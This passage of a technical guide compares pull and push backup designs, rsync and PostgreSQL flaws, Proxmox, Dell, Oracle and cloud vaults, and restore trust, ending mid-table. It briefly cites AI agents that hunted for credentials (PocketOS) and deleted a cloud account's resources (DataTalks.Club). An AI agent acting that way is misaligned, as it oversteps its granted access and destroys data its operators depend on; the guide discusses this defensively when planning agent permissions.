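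A spare key is useful only if it decrypts the latest backup. An intruder on production could switch to a new key a month before deleting anything, and every copy in a 30-day store would then be encrypted with a key the company doesn't have. The nightly test restore should therefore use the key from the company's own records, never one fetched from production. The test machine will then hold a working key, so it needs as much protection as the safe.

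### AI agents on the backup side

The company might also ask an AI agent to check for failed backup jobs, free up space or answer questions about old copies. With pull, that agent works on the same server that holds the credentials for production. If the server held forty root logins and the agent searched for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did, it could find a way into every machine the company owns.

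A read-only role is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, though it seems the obvious choice for such an agent. Veeam's Backup Viewer is one such role. In October 2026, CESNET's *Veeam Backup & Replication opravuje 3 zraniteľnosti*, a notice from the Czech academic network, described a flaw that let a user with this role run any code through one of Veeam's services, which could have been enough to reach the stored passwords. A second flaw let the same role change or delete a master encryption key. Veeam has fixed both.

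Many of these tasks don't require a login to the backup product. The backup server can send the agent's machine a nightly report with the result, size and age of each copy. If the agent finds a problem, it can suggest a change for a person to make.

An agent that must run commands on the backup server should have its own account there, without permission to read the pull keys or delete backups. A different agent should maintain production, so that no single agent can delete both the production data and its backups.

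## Can a compromised production system attack the backup system that reads from it?

A compromised production system can attack the backup system if the program that reads from production has an exploitable flaw. A backup server that pulls has to interpret everything production sends, including file names, sizes, links and checksums. Someone with full control of the database server can replace the program that answers the backup server with one that sends malformed data. Restricting the backup server's SSH key doesn't prevent this, because the restriction only limits what the backup server may request and doesn't check the replies.

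### The rsync flaws of January 2025

The company pulls its orders with rsync. In a pull, the backup machine opens the connection, so rsync calls it the client and calls production the server. On 14 January 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates security disclosures, published *Rsync contains six vulnerabilities*, a notice covering versions 3.3.0 and earlier. According to the notice, an attacker who controls a server could read and write arbitrary files on any client that connects. Version 3.4.0 fixed all six flaws.

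Three of the flaws matter for pull. CVE-2024-12086 (a CVE number is the standard identifier for a disclosed flaw) let a server work out the contents of files on the client. CERT/CC says this flaw occurs when files are copied from client to server, which would make it a problem for push. However, in *receiver*, the maintainer's note on the fix, Tridgell (2024) describes a malicious sender learning about files outside the receiver's destination folder, and in a pull, production is the sender. CVE-2024-12087 let a server write files outside the folder the client had chosen. CVE-2024-12088 defeated an option for skipping unsafe links, which could have much the same result.

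CERT/CC gives SSH keys as an example of what an attacker could steal. On the company's backup server, those could include the pull keys for the other 39 machines, so an intruder on one production server could use the backup server to reach the rest. CERT/CC also warns that an attacker could overwrite a start-up file such as `.bashrc` to run malicious code. On the backup server, that code could delete any copies that the account running rsync has permission to delete.

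*RSYNC* (Tait, 2025), Red Hat's disclosure, gives these three flaws severity scores of 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10. The scores are moderate partly because they are based on a user having to act, such as by connecting to the malicious server. A pull backup connects automatically every night, so the scores probably understate the risk to a backup server.

### Later rsync flaws

The rsync project warned in advisories from 2015 and 2018 that receiving files from an untrusted machine was risky, and researchers found several more flaws of this kind in 2026. Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.4.3 released*, announced six fixes on 20 May, including one for a flaw that let a malicious server crash any client pulling from it with default settings. *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs* (Tridgell, 2026) followed on 12 August.

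One of those 33, CVE-2026-53789, undermines the main reason for using pull. It affects backup servers that use `--delete` to mirror production's deletions. A malicious sender could extend those deletions to files outside the destination folder, according to *CVE-2026-53789* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws. Production could have destroyed any older copies kept in ordinary folders that rsync could write to, without holding a credential for the backup server. The company's file-system snapshots would have survived.

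The table lists what a compromised production machine could do to an unpatched backup server through rsync. The 7.1 score uses a newer version of the scoring system than the others.

| Flaw | Effect on the backup server | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-12086 | Reveals the contents of its files | 3.4.0 | 6.1 |
| CVE-2024-12087 | Writes files outside the chosen folder | 3.4.0 | 6.5 |
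| CVE-2024-12088 | Gets past the check for unsafe links | 3.4.0 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-43620 | Crashes rsync during a pull | 3.4.3 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-53789 | Deletes files outside the chosen folder | 3.5.0 | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-70462 | Disables the time limit on a stalled transfer | 3.5.0 | Medium |

Some flaws instead expose production to attack from the backup system. Ubuntu's *USN-8349-1* (2026) covers CVE-2025-10158, which might let anyone with read access to an rsync server disrupt it. *Open-source file sync tool rsync 3.5.2 fixes a CPU exhaustion flaw* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another, in versions up to 3.5.1, that lets a malicious receiver tie up the sender's processor. An intruder on the backup server could use this second flaw to slow down production, even with a read-only key.

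### Dumping a PostgreSQL database

PostgreSQL's export tool, pg_dump, logs in to the live database, queries it for the definition of each table and other object, and then copies the contents. Anyone who can create objects in the database therefore controls part of what pg_dump reads.

PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-7348* (2024) describes a flaw that let a user who could create tables run SQL functions as the user making the dump, which is often a superuser with unrestricted rights in the database. PostgreSQL scored it 8.8 and fixed it on 8 August 2024 in versions 16.4, 15.8, 14.13, 13.16 and 12.20. The harm falls on the production database, whichever machine runs pg_dump. An AI agent with permission only to create tables could have gained the dump user's rights during the nightly export. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-15741* (2026) describes a flaw with a similar effect, fixed in August 2026. A dump account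 with no right to change data would have limited the damage from the 2024 flaw.

Other flaws endanger the machine that runs pg_dump. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-19385* (2026) let someone who could create database objects run code under the operating-system account that ran pg_dump. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-6477* (2026) let a database superuser overwrite part of pg_dump's memory. Both have a severity score of 8.8. If the backup server ran pg_dump over the network, an attacker on production could use either flaw to get into the backup server. At the company, the database server makes its own export and the backup server only collects the finished file, so the attacker's code would run on a machine the attacker already controls.

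Because of this run of flaws, *Eleven CVEs walk into a release*, a post on the PostgreSQL blog The Build, advises against using pg_dump on any server where the reader would not also run psql, PostgreSQL's interactive client, as a superuser. That advice is hard to follow for a backup system meant to survive a compromised production server. Running the export on production avoids the problem during the backup, but a dump can also carry code that runs when somebody restores it.

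PostgreSQL's pg_basebackup, which copies a database's files instead of exporting its contents, has had a similar flaw. According to *CVE-2026-6475* (2026), a superuser on the original database could overwrite unrelated files on the receiving machine when pg_basebackup used one of its output formats. PostgreSQL points out that anyone who starts a database from the copy has to trust that superuser anyway, so the flaw matters only if something happens to the machine or the files before the database is started. It therefore matters for a backup server that stores the copy without ever starting it.

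### Borg inside the client's file system

One of Borg's pull methods runs production's code on the backup server even when no program has a flaw. The backup server mounts production's whole file system over SSHFS and then uses `chroot`, a command that makes a program treat a chosen folder as the root of the disk. Borg can then look up user and group names in production's files, so the backup records the right owners. But the shell and other programs in that folder also come from production. BorgBackup warns that the backup server will execute production's code and that administrators should use this method only if they fully trust production.

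The manual's example also mounts the backup repository and the backup server's device files inside the same folder, and its commands need root rights on the backup server. An intruder who had altered the shell on production could therefore have it run as root on the backup server the following night, with access to the old backups. This method also gives the backup server a root login on production, so an intruder on either system could destroy the other.

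BorgBackup suggests storing numeric user and group IDs and leaving out `chroot`. The backup would lack the names, but the company could still restore the right owners on a machine with the same numbering. The socat and SSH-agent methods avoid the issue because Borg runs on the production system, where it can look up the names.

### Is push any safer?

A push server also has to interpret production's data. It first checks the client's credential, which blocks outsiders, but an intruder on the database server has a valid credential. Authentication has the same limitation in a pull system, because checking production's identity only confirms that the malformed data came from the right machine.

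The most serious rsync flaw of January 2025, CVE-2024-12084, put servers at risk. It had a severity score of 9.8 and affected versions from 3.2.7 up to the fix. Combined with CVE-2024-12085, it let a client with only anonymous read access run code on a machine that offered files through rsync's server program, the daemon. A backup server that accepted pushes through the daemon would have been exposed to every client that could connect. Tridgell's May 2026 announcement included CVE-2026-43618, scored 8.1, which let a malicious sender extract passwords and other data from a receiving daemon's memory.

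FreeBSD's summary of rsync 3.5.0 lists 16 of the 33 flaws under headings about the daemon and only two under "client-side", but the 16 include the deletion flaw that threatens pulling clients. These counts do not prove that the client is safer, because the audit concentrated on the daemon and on how rsync handles file paths.

A backup server that receives pushes also has to accept connections, so an attacker can choose when and how often to attack it. One that pulls can refuse all incoming connections and contact production once a night, but an attacker who compromises it may get the keys it uses to pull backups.

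Some push tools give the backup server much less to interpret. For example, restic's server stores encrypted pieces without reading the file names or links inside, though it still has to handle requests correctly. How much data the backup system interprets probably matters more than whether backups are pushed or pulled.

### Isolating the reader

The company can plan for the reading program to fall under an attacker's control one day. The aim is to give that program nothing useful that an intruder on production doesn't already have. A nightly run could work like this:

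1. The scheduler on the backup server starts a disposable virtual machine. It contains one pull key, for the database server, and its firewall allows connections only to that server.
2. rsync runs inside it under an ordinary account and writes the export to a landing area, a separate file system with a size limit.
3. The scheduler shuts down the virtual machine and discards it.
4. A different account, which the virtual machine cannot use, takes a snapshot of the landing area and later prunes old snapshots.

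An intruder who took over rsync during step 2 could spoil that night's copy and log in to the database server, but they could already do both. They would not find the other 39 pull keys or be able to delete earlier snapshots. This protection depends on each production machine having its own virtual machine and landing area. If all forty shared a virtual machine and landing area, an intruder from the database server could read or corrupt the others' latest copies.

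A container, which isolates a program but shares the host's operating-system kernel, would use less memory. It would also be a weaker barrier, because a flaw in the kernel could let the intruder out. Running rsync under its own unprivileged account would be weaker still, but much better than running it as root.

The account in step 4 should not open the files it protects. It can take a file-system snapshot without opening them, but copying them elsewhere as root could bring the danger back. According to rsync's release notes, 11 of the 33 flaws in version 3.5.0 involved a local user planting a link that a more privileged rsync then followed. An intruder in the landing area could have planted such a link for the second account's copying job to follow.

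If production encrypts the orders, with a raw ZFS send or a public key, the backup server never has to interpret them. Encryption does not protect against flaws in the transfer software, because production still supplies the file names and checksums that rsync reads. ZFS has a similar weakness because the kernel interprets the incoming stream, and a kernel flaw could be worse than one in an ordinary program.

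For a single encrypted export, the company could avoid using rsync. The pull key would run one fixed command on production that outputs the file, and the backup server would save the output under a name it sets itself, up to a fixed size. The receiving program would not have to process file names, links or deletions, though the SSH client would still have to be secure. However, the backup server would have to copy the whole file every night, which is 20 GB in the earlier example.

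Rewriting the reader in a safer language also helps. In *How my minimal, memory-safe Go rsync steers clear of vulnerabilities*, Stapelberg (2026) checks his small version of rsync against the flaws disclosed in the original since January 2025, and the work uncovered more of them. A memory-safe language prevents programs from reading or writing outside their allotted memory, which removes the cause of several crashes and leaks. It doesn't stop a program from following a link and writing to the wrong folder, so the reader still needs isolation.

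### Patching

The backup server should get these updates first, because it reads from every production machine. CERT/CC notes that many backup products include rsync, so updating the operating system's copy may leave another one unpatched. Tridgell supplied Linux distributions with fixes for the older versions 3.2.7 and 3.4.1, so the version number alone may not show whether a machine is vulnerable. An administrator should check the distribution's security notice to find out.

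Updates can also break backups. Debian warns that version 3.5.0 refuses to follow some links in the destination path that earlier versions accepted. If a job fails for this reason, `--insecure-links` restores the old behaviour but gives up part of the protection. It is safer to correct the path or the link's owner and then test a restore.

Production is the next system to upgrade. Version 3.5.0 also fixed ways to bypass rrsync, the script that limits the company's pull key to one directory. With an older version, an intruder on the backup server might have been able to read files on production beyond the exported orders. Part of that fix works only on Linux.

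### How much isolation pull still provides

These flaws add little to the risk from honest mistakes. To delete copies on a separate pull server, the PocketOS agent would have had to replace the program that answers that server and exploit an unpatched flaw. An agent trying to fix a credential mismatch is very unlikely to do that by accident.

A determined intruder, or an agent looking for a way to reach the backups, is a more serious concern. Whoever controls production can prepare a malicious reply and wait for the backup server to connect. CERT/CC's notice and Tridgell's announcements don't mention any attacks through these flaws, but attackers can study each fix to learn where to look on machines that haven't installed it. AI is also helping people find such flaws. For example, rsync's release notes credit one of the 33 reports to the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI.

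With pull backups, production doesn't hold a credential for the copies, but it may still be able to reach them. If the company ran rsync with `--delete` as root and kept its old copies in ordinary folders on the same disk, the safety of those copies would have depended on rsync handling every hostile reply from production correctly. CVE-2026-53789 was present in every rsync version before August 2026.

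## How do recovery vaults and cloud services combine the two directions?

In a two-stage backup, production pushes to a first store and an isolated system pulls from that store, so neither has a login on the other. Commercial recovery vaults also let production send the data, but the isolated side controls when the link is open. In cloud services, the provider makes the copy, and whether it is a push or a pull depends on whose role is used to request it.

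### Two stages on Proxmox Backup Server

Proxmox Backup Server is an open-source backup server, used mainly with Proxmox VE, a platform for running virtual machines. Suppose the company, now with forty production servers, installs it on two machines, one near production and one in another building. A night could go like this:

1. At 1 a.m., each production server pushes its backup to the first backup server, using an API token of its own.
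2. At 3 a.m., the second backup server logs in to the first with a read-only account and pulls the new snapshots. Proxmox calls this a sync job.
3. Later, each backup server prunes its own snapshots under its own rules.

The Proxmox (2026) manual for version 4.1.6 recommends giving each host or cluster its own token, with a single role that covers one namespace, a folder-like division of the store. A new token has no permissions until an administrator grants some, whereas the token the agent found at PocketOS could do everything from the start. As with separate pull keys, an administrator can revoke a leaked token without affecting the others.

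A token can have far fewer permissions than the user it belongs to, but never more. In one of the manual's examples, a user has full rights over a datastore (the place where the server keeps its copies), while that user's token can only make backups. Production should hold the token and never the user's password. An intruder who found the password could delete the backups as the user, or give the token more permissions, since users can always change the permissions of their own tokens. Creating a separate user for each server, with only the rights that server's token needs, is safer still.

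### Can the owner of a backup delete it?

Proxmox Backup Server records an owner for each series of snapshots, normally the account that made the first one. Guides and forum posts differ on whether that owner can delete them. According to Proxmox, an owner needs the privilege `Datastore.Prune` to delete its snapshots. The privilege `Datastore.Backup` lets an account create snapshots, and read and verify those it owns.

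Administrators assign these privileges through the fixed roles listed in Proxmox's *acl.cfg*. `DatastoreBackup` lets an account back up and restore what it owns, and `DatastorePowerUser` adds pruning. The release notes in Proxmox's *Roadmap* show no change to this rule in version 4.2, released on 29 April 2026. The company's production tokens should have the `DatastoreBackup` role.

The disagreement probably comes from Proxmox VE, which has its own permissions. In the forum thread *Allow users to see and restore backups but not delete them*, an administrator wanted to do this in Proxmox VE, but respondents said it was impossible because the `VM.Backup` privilege covers viewing, restoring and deleting together. One respondent suggested giving the Proxmox VE host append-only access to a Proxmox Backup Server and pruning backups on that server. An engineer might still see a delete button in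 Proxmox VE, but the backup server would refuse the request.

Retention settings on the production side can undo this arrangement. In *User permissions for backup jobs, retention rules*, a user had set Proxmox VE to keep five backups of each machine but found many more, because the host's account didn't have permission to prune old ones on the backup server. Someone replied that the user could either grant that permission or move the pruning to the backup server, and thought moving it might be better. The user then added the `DatastorePowerUser` role, which lets production delete its own backups.

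Proxmox also states that a compromised client cannot alter existing backups, because the server does not rewrite data it already has. As with restic's server, this protection depends on the server software. The November 2025 release notes for version 4.1 mention a fix that improves protection against malicious backup clients when the server stores data in S3-style object storage.

### The second server and vanished snapshots

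The second server needs an account on the first that can read every machine's backups, which the `DatastoreReader` role allows. An account with only `DatastoreBackup` can read just the snapshots it owns. Since the production tokens own all the company's snapshots, a sync job using such an account would copy nothing.

When a sync job's `remove-vanished` option is on, the second server deletes any snapshots, series and namespaces that no longer exist on the first. This saves disk space, but as with rsync's `--delete`, someone who empties the first server also empties the second.

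Suppose an intruder takes over the first server at noon on a Thursday and deletes everything. The second server still has the copies it pulled at 3 a.m. If `remove-vanished` is on, the next job, at 3 a.m. on Friday, will delete them. If it is off, the second server keeps them until its own pruning rules remove them. Proxmox recommends leaving the option off for this reason. The option requires the `Datastore.Prune` privilege on the second server, so an administrator can add another safeguard by setting up the job from an account without that privilege.

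Proxmox expects that sync jobs will probably fail if ransomware hits the source, and that the failure will trigger a notification. But an empty source may not count as a failure. In a sample log in the same manual, a sync job finds no backups on the remote server, reports no new data to pull, and ends with "TASK OK". The company's second server could log the same message every night after the Thursday attack, so it needs an alarm on the age of its newest copy, just as a single pull server does.

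With `remove-vanished` off, the second server needs its own pruning job and can keep copies for much longer. The manual's example for a ten-year archive keeps the last 3 snapshots, plus 13 daily, 8 weekly, 11 monthly and 9 yearly, for a total of 44. Days and weeks without a backup don't count toward these limits, so no snapshot expires just because new ones have stopped arriving.

These rules still depend on dates that the second server did not set. An intruder in control of the first server could probably invent enough snapshots with future dates to fill all 44 places. To prevent the loss of a good snapshot, the second server's administrator can mark it as protected, which blocks pruning and manual deletion until somebody removes the mark. Sync jobs do not copy the mark, so an intruder cannot remove it by clearing it on the first server. The administrator therefore has to set it on the second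 server, for example once a month after a successful test restore.

The first server should also keep its snapshots for longer than the second is ever likely to be down. If the first keeps seven daily snapshots and the second is down for ten days, the second will permanently lack about three nights of snapshots.

### What an intruder on each machine could destroy

The table applies when the three kinds of machine have separate administrator logins and the intruder fully controls one machine but has found no software flaw that gives access to another.

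| Machine | Credentials it holds | What an intruder could destroy | What would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A production server | A token that can add backups to one namespace | Its live data and its future backups | Its existing copies on both backup servers |
| First backup server | None for production or the second server | Every copy it stores, and the supply of new ones | Production, and the copies already on the second server |
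| Second backup server | A read-only account on the first | Every copy it stores | Production and the first server's copies |

In the single-stage pull, the company's backup server held keys for forty production machines. Neither backup server holds such keys in this arrangement, so it avoids the main objection to pull. It also avoids the main objection to push, because production can write to only one of the two stores. If a mistake in a token's role let production delete everything on the first server, the second would still have its copies.

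An intruder on either backup server could read all the backups unless the production machines had encrypted them first. Proxmox's client can encrypt backups, and a sync job can skip unencrypted snapshots. The second server also has to interpret data from the first, so it needs prompt updates, though it reads from only one machine rather than forty.

A company can easily lose the separation between logins by connecting its backup servers to a central directory. Proxmox Backup Server can accept accounts from Active Directory and other central directories, which is convenient for a company with many administrators. But if both backup servers accepted production accounts, an intruder who reset one password, as Storm-0501 did, might be able to log in to production and both backup servers. The second backup server should have local accounts and require a second authentication factor.

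The design costs more, since the company pays for two stores and maintains two servers. The second store is also always behind the first. If an intruder destroyed production and the first server at 2:30 a.m., after the night's push but before the pull, the company would have to restore from the previous night's copies.

### Push sync jobs

Since version 3.3, a sync job can also push from the first server to the second. This helps when the first server cannot accept incoming connections, for example because it is behind a firewall or address translation. But the first server then holds a login for the second, so an intruder on the first server can use whatever rights that login has.

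A push job needs privileges to read the backups on the first server, and privileges whose names begin with `Remote` to act on the second. One `Remote` privilege lets the job add backups to the second server, another lets it remove snapshots that have vanished from the first, and a third lets it remove whole namespaces, regardless of who owns the backups in them. The first server itself checks all these privileges before it sends anything, but an intruder with full control of that server could ignore the checks and use the stored login directly. Only the limits that the second server places on that login are dependable, so Proxmox advises giving it few permissions there.

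The company could give the login only the `DatastoreBackup` role on the second server and leave the pruning to that server. The first server could then add copies but not delete them, the same limit production has on the first server. Proxmox strongly advises a separate login for each push job. The second server assigns everything pushed through one login to the same owner, so two jobs that share a login might remove each other's snapshots if `remove-vanished` is on.

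Since version 4.2, a push job can encrypt snapshots before sending them, which is a reason to choose push for a company that rents space on a server whose operator it does not trust with the data. The key stays on the sending server, so the company needs another copy elsewhere in case it loses that server.

### Dell's Cyber Recovery vault

Large companies often buy the second stage as a finished product. Dell's PowerProtect Cyber Recovery uses two storage appliances, one in production and one in the vault, and a management server that also sits inside the vault. Dell (2022) describes a dedicated link between the appliances. A scheduled run has four steps:

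1. The software on the management server switches on the vault appliance's replication network interface.
2. The production appliance sends the data that has changed since the last run.
3. The software switches the interface off again.
4. It makes a separate copy inside the vault and applies a retention lock.

Production's appliance sends the data, as in a push, but production cannot open the link. Dell states that the operation is controlled from the secure side, "not from production". An intruder on production can therefore wait for the next run but cannot start one. Dell's *Overview* adds that the production appliance removes duplicate data before sending, which keeps the connection short.

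Dell calls this a logical air gap, which its *Cyber Recovery solution components* describes as a physical connection with logical isolation. The cable stays in place, and software controls whether it carries traffic. The protection is weaker than unplugging the cable, because it depends on the management server and the appliance working correctly.

The software can stop a transfer that runs past its allotted time. If somebody discovers a break-in, a security officer or an administrator can also "secure" the vault by hand. The software then performs no replication, even if a run is due. The company could do the same on its second Proxmox server by disabling the sync job. In both cases, staff should also suspend any pruning.

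A short connection limits an intruder who needs time to explore the vault. It does much less against one who has prepared an attack, because a malicious reply or a corrupted backup may take only seconds to send. A replica that mirrors its source would also copy a mass deletion, but Dell's separate, locked copies from earlier runs would remain.

To detect corrupted data, Dell offers CyberSense, which checks the copies inside the vault for signs of ransomware. Dell says it detects corruption with "up to 99.5 percent confidence", but this sales figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks Dell tested. The program runs where production administrators can't switch it off.

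### Oracle's virtual air gap

A company can pair two of Oracle's Recovery Appliances, which back up Oracle databases. Oracle's *Configuring Replication with a Virtual Air Gap* calls the production-side appliance "upstream" and the one in the vault "downstream". The vault's replication network starts out closed. An administrator in the vault opens it, by hand or on a schedule, for a limited time (60 minutes by default).

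A program called the watcher runs on the upstream appliance. It checks whether the vault's network is available and resumes sending when it is. When the time runs out, the vault closes its network and the watcher pauses. If the vault opens once a day for the default one hour, its network is closed for the other 23 hours.

The vault's administrator has to choose an opening long enough for the data. At full speed, a 10-gigabit link carries 4.5 TB in an hour. A first copy of 20 TB would need at least five one-hour openings, and probably more on a real link. If a day's changes take longer to send than the opening allows, the vault falls further behind every day. An administrator might then leave the network permanently open, which takes a single command. The company should set an alarm for that change.

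Oracle's timer controls only the replication network, so the vault's other networks, such as the one for administration, need separate protection. Oracle also requires the upstream appliance to have SSH access to the one in the vault before an administrator sets up the link. If that access still worked over another network and came with administrator rights, an intruder upstream might be able to open the vault despite the timer.

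Dell's and Oracle's vaults both accept an incoming transfer while they are open, so they can receive data without a login that can read the production side. The company's second Proxmox server makes an outgoing connection instead and can refuse incoming ones all the time. But it has an account on the first server, and an intruder could use that account to read backups.

### A removable disk as a small vault

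A small company can let a person control the link. Proxmox Backup Server can keep a datastore on a removable disk and start a sync job as soon as someone connects it. Since version 4.1, it can also unmount the disk when the job finishes. An employee could connect a disk every Friday and take it to another building after the job ends.

While the disk is connected, the backup server has full control of it, so an intruder on the server could erase it. Using two disks in alternate weeks would limit the loss, as long as nobody connects both at once. The employee should also check that the newest copy is readable on a different machine before relying on it.

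### Copies ordered by a role in the cloud

Dell also offers its vault on AWS and Azure. In a paper about the Azure version, Dell describes the same management software switching the replication interface on and off. But in the cloud, the appliance, the software and the network are all in a customer account. Whoever owns that account could delete all three together, as the agent did at DataTalks.Club, so the vault needs an account that production's administrators can't enter.

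Cloud providers also offer their own backup services, which don't require either side to keep a key on disk. The provider's service copies the data under a role, a named set of permissions that the customer grants it. The direction of trust depends on which side's role is used to start the copy and what that role allows on the other side.

### AWS: a copy job or a shared snapshot

Suppose the company moves its database to AWS and opens two accounts, one for production and one for backups. AWS Backup, Amazon's backup service, keeps copies in vaults. Before production can push a copy, the backup account must set a policy on its vault that allows copies from the production account. A copy job in the production account then uses a role in that account to send each new backup to the vault. Both accounts must belong to the same AWS organisation, a group of accounts under one management account.

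Once a copy arrives, it belongs to the backup account, and the production account cannot delete it. But the copy job sets how long the copy will last. An intruder in the production account could create copies that expire after a day, or stop making them, though older copies would keep their original expiry dates. The backup account can set a minimum retention period on its vault, and AWS then rejects any copy job with a shorter retention period.

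To let the backup account pull a copy, production takes a snapshot of a disk or database and adds the backup account's number to the list of accounts that may use it. The backup account then copies the snapshot under its own role and with its own expiry date. For disks, Amazon's Data Lifecycle Manager can automate both steps, with one policy in production that shares each snapshot and another in the backup account that copies it.

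Production can still prevent the pull by not sharing a snapshot, or by deleting one before it has been copied. Once the copy is complete, production has no control over it, as long as the backup account has encrypted it with its own key. If the copy depended on production's key, an intruder could disable that key and make the copy unreadable.

The backup account needs no rights in production for the copy job, while with the shared snapshot it can read what production has shared but cannot change the live disk or log in to the server. Pulling the shared snapshot also lets the backup account choose the expiry date, so this method suits a company that worries most about its production administrators.

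Neither method protects against somebody who controls the whole organisation. When a company creates an account through its AWS organisation, AWS by default adds a role that gives the management account full administrator rights over the new one. An engineer or agent with a powerful login in the management account could therefore enter both accounts and delete the data and any unlocked copies. The company should keep everyday work out of the management account.

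AWS supplies separate sets of permissions for backups and restores, and the default role that AWS Backup creates has both. The company can instead create one role that only makes backups and another that only restores, and restrict who may use the second. It would normally copy a backup from the backup account's ordinary vault back to production before restoring it.

### Azure: a reader role and a restore role

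Azure Backup gives each vault an identity of its own, an account that Azure manages and that has no password for an administrator to copy. For disk backups, the customer grants this identity up to three roles:

- Disk Backup Reader, on the disk to be copied.
- Disk Snapshot Contributor, on the resource group (a container for related cloud resources) that will hold the snapshots.
- Disk Restore Operator, on the resource group that will receive a restored disk.

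The vault starts the copy under its own identity, so this is a pull. The nightly job needs only the first two roles. The company could grant the restore role just for the duration of a restore, so the vault would have no standing permission to create disks in production.

A pull by role does not guarantee a separate copy. In the standard form of disk backup, Azure keeps the snapshots in the same subscription as the original disk, even if the vault is in a different subscription. An owner of the production subscription can therefore delete the snapshots without touching the vault. Storm-0501 had that level of control and deleted disk snapshots along with the data. The company would need another copy that the owner of the production subscription cannot reach.

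The roles differ for other kinds of data. For files in Azure's object storage, one role, Storage Account Backup Contributor, covers both backup and restore, so the company can't separate the two as neatly.

Azure also has roles for the people who run backups. A Backup Operator can start backups and restores but cannot delete backup data, while a Backup Contributor can. An AI agent that looks after failed jobs should have at most the Backup Operator role. If it only needs to read reports, the Backup Reader role is enough.

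### Google Cloud's backup vaults

In Google Cloud, the company can put a backup vault in a different project from its virtual machines. A project is Google's basic unit for grouping resources and permissions. The vault has a service agent, an account that Google runs on the customer's behalf. An administrator in the production project grants this agent the Backup and DR Compute Engine Operator role, and the agent then copies the machines on the schedule in a backup plan.

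This is also a pull, but unlike Azure's disk snapshots, the copies are stored outside the production project. Each vault has a minimum retention period, during which nobody can delete a backup from it. Production's administrators can still stop new copies by detaching the plan or revoking the agent's role.

The agent's role lets it restore machines as well as copy them, so the vault has more power over production than it would with read-only access. An intruder can't simply copy the agent's credentials, but one who gained the right to order restores could have the service create machines in production. The company can reduce this risk by giving the Backup User and Restore User roles to different engineers or agents. A Backup User can apply existing plans but not restore, and a Restore User can restore but not create plans.

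| Arrangement | Whose role orders the copy | Who can stop new copies | Who can delete copies | What a restore needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS copy job | Production's | Either account | The backup account | A role with restore permissions, usually after copying the backup back |
| AWS shared snapshot | The backup account's | Either account | The backup account | A snapshot shared back, and permission in production to create a disk or database from it |
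| Azure disk backup | The vault's identity | Production, by removing the reader role, or the vault's administrator | The vault's administrator, or whoever controls the snapshots' resource group | Disk Restore Operator for the vault's identity |
| Google backup vault | The vault's service agent | Production, by detaching the plan or removing the agent's role, or the vault's administrator | The vault's administrator, after the minimum retention period | Restore User for the person, and the operator role for the agent in the receiving project |

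In every row, production can stop new copies, so the company needs an alarm in the backup account, vault or project that goes off when copies stop arriving. The rows differ more in who can delete copies. Production's own administrators can delete Azure's disk snapshots, even though the vault's identity pulls them.

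## What trust does a restore require?

Restoring data to production requires trust in both whoever writes the old data back and the data itself. In BorgBackup's words, "the counterpart of a pull backup is a push restore". The company's backup server has so far only read a directory of exported orders, and it cannot restore them with its read-only key.

In a push restore, the backup system writes the copy into production, while in a pull restore, production fetches the copy from the backup system. The same system doesn't have to initiate both the backup and the restore, so a company can have its backup system pull backups every night and still let production fetch a copy when it needs one.

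Suppose the engineer empties the orders table by mistake at 3 p.m., and the backup server has a good copy from 2 a.m. The company could restore the orders in four ways.

### A write login that is always ready

The simplest restore in BorgBackup's manual needs a root login on production. The backup server mounts production's whole file system on a local folder and extracts the chosen snapshot over it. A shorter variant streams the snapshot over SSH as a tar archive and unpacks it in production's root directory, but the tar format loses some of what Borg records.

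If the company keeps that login ready all year, the backup administrator can restore at any hour without help from production. An intruder on the backup server could use the same login to overwrite the orders with an old or altered copy.

Restoring only some of the files can also endanger the backup server. To match file owners with production's current list of users, BorgBackup again uses `chroot`, which runs production's programs on the backup server. After a break-in, an administrator has most reason to distrust those programs. The manual's full restore avoids running them by using numeric IDs.

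A standing credential can be much narrower than root. The company could let the backup server add files to one "incoming" directory on the database server and do nothing else there. An intruder could leave a malicious file in that directory, but only production's administrator could load it into the database.

### A credential for one restore

The company could instead create the write permission on the day:

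1. The backup administrator creates a new SSH key pair on the backup server and sends the public key to production's administrator.
2. Production's administrator adds it to the database server with a two-hour expiry time and one permitted command, which saves an export in a new directory.
3. The backup server sends the 2 a.m. copy.
4. Production's administrator closes the session, removes the key and loads the orders.

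BorgBackup's advice to use a new key for each pull also applies to restores, because nobody can reuse the key for another purpose. A company can do much the same in the cloud by granting Azure's restore role for a single restore.

Limiting which command the key can run matters as much as limiting how long the key works. With two hours of root access, an intruder on the backup server could install another way into production that would still work after the key was removed. Key expiry also blocks only new logins, so an open session continues until somebody closes it.

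This method needs an administrator on each side and a database server that still works. It is worth practising, because an engineer working alone at 3 a.m. may be tempted to create a permanent key and forget about it.

### Production fetches the copy

In a pull restore, the database server logs in to the backup system with a read-only credential, downloads the copy to a spare directory and loads it. The backup system doesn't need write access to production. Borg's socat tunnel can work this way, because production can also run the extract command through it.

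The disadvantage is that production can read old copies. If the credential is always valid, an intruder on the database server can download the whole backup history. To limit this exposure, the backup administrator could put only the chosen copy on a separate transfer machine and let production read it for an hour. The backup server could then keep refusing all incoming connections.

A read-only credential keeps production from changing the copies, but production can still restore a bad one. An intruder on the backup server could replace the export with an altered one and wait for somebody to fetch it. Production also has to interpret the data it receives, so the intruder could use software flaws like those in rsync to attack it.

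A pull restore is better suited to recovering from a mistake than from a break-in. NCSC's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* tells organisations to connect backups only to devices they know to be clean, and a machine that an intruder has compromised does not meet that condition.

### A new server that takes over

The company can also restore to a new database server and keep the old one, disconnected and unchanged, for comparison and investigation. An administrator installs the new server from a trusted image and gives the backup server full write access to it, which is safe because the new server is still empty. The backup server loads the copy, the staff check it, and the administrator then directs the website to the new server.

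Before switching production to the new machine, the administrator must remove the backup server's login from it. Otherwise the backup server will again have standing write access to production.

Whoever controls the switch can now do the most harm, for example by sending customers to a database that is months out of date. But the old database still exists, so the administrator can switch back and merge any orders that went to the wrong place. The method takes more time and needs a spare server. Some services don't allow it, such as Railway, whose volume backups restore only into the same project and environment.

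Production's own administrators can overwrite live data in every arrangement, so the table lists who else can.

| Arrangement | Who else can overwrite live data | Who can read old copies | What an intruder who controls the requester could do |
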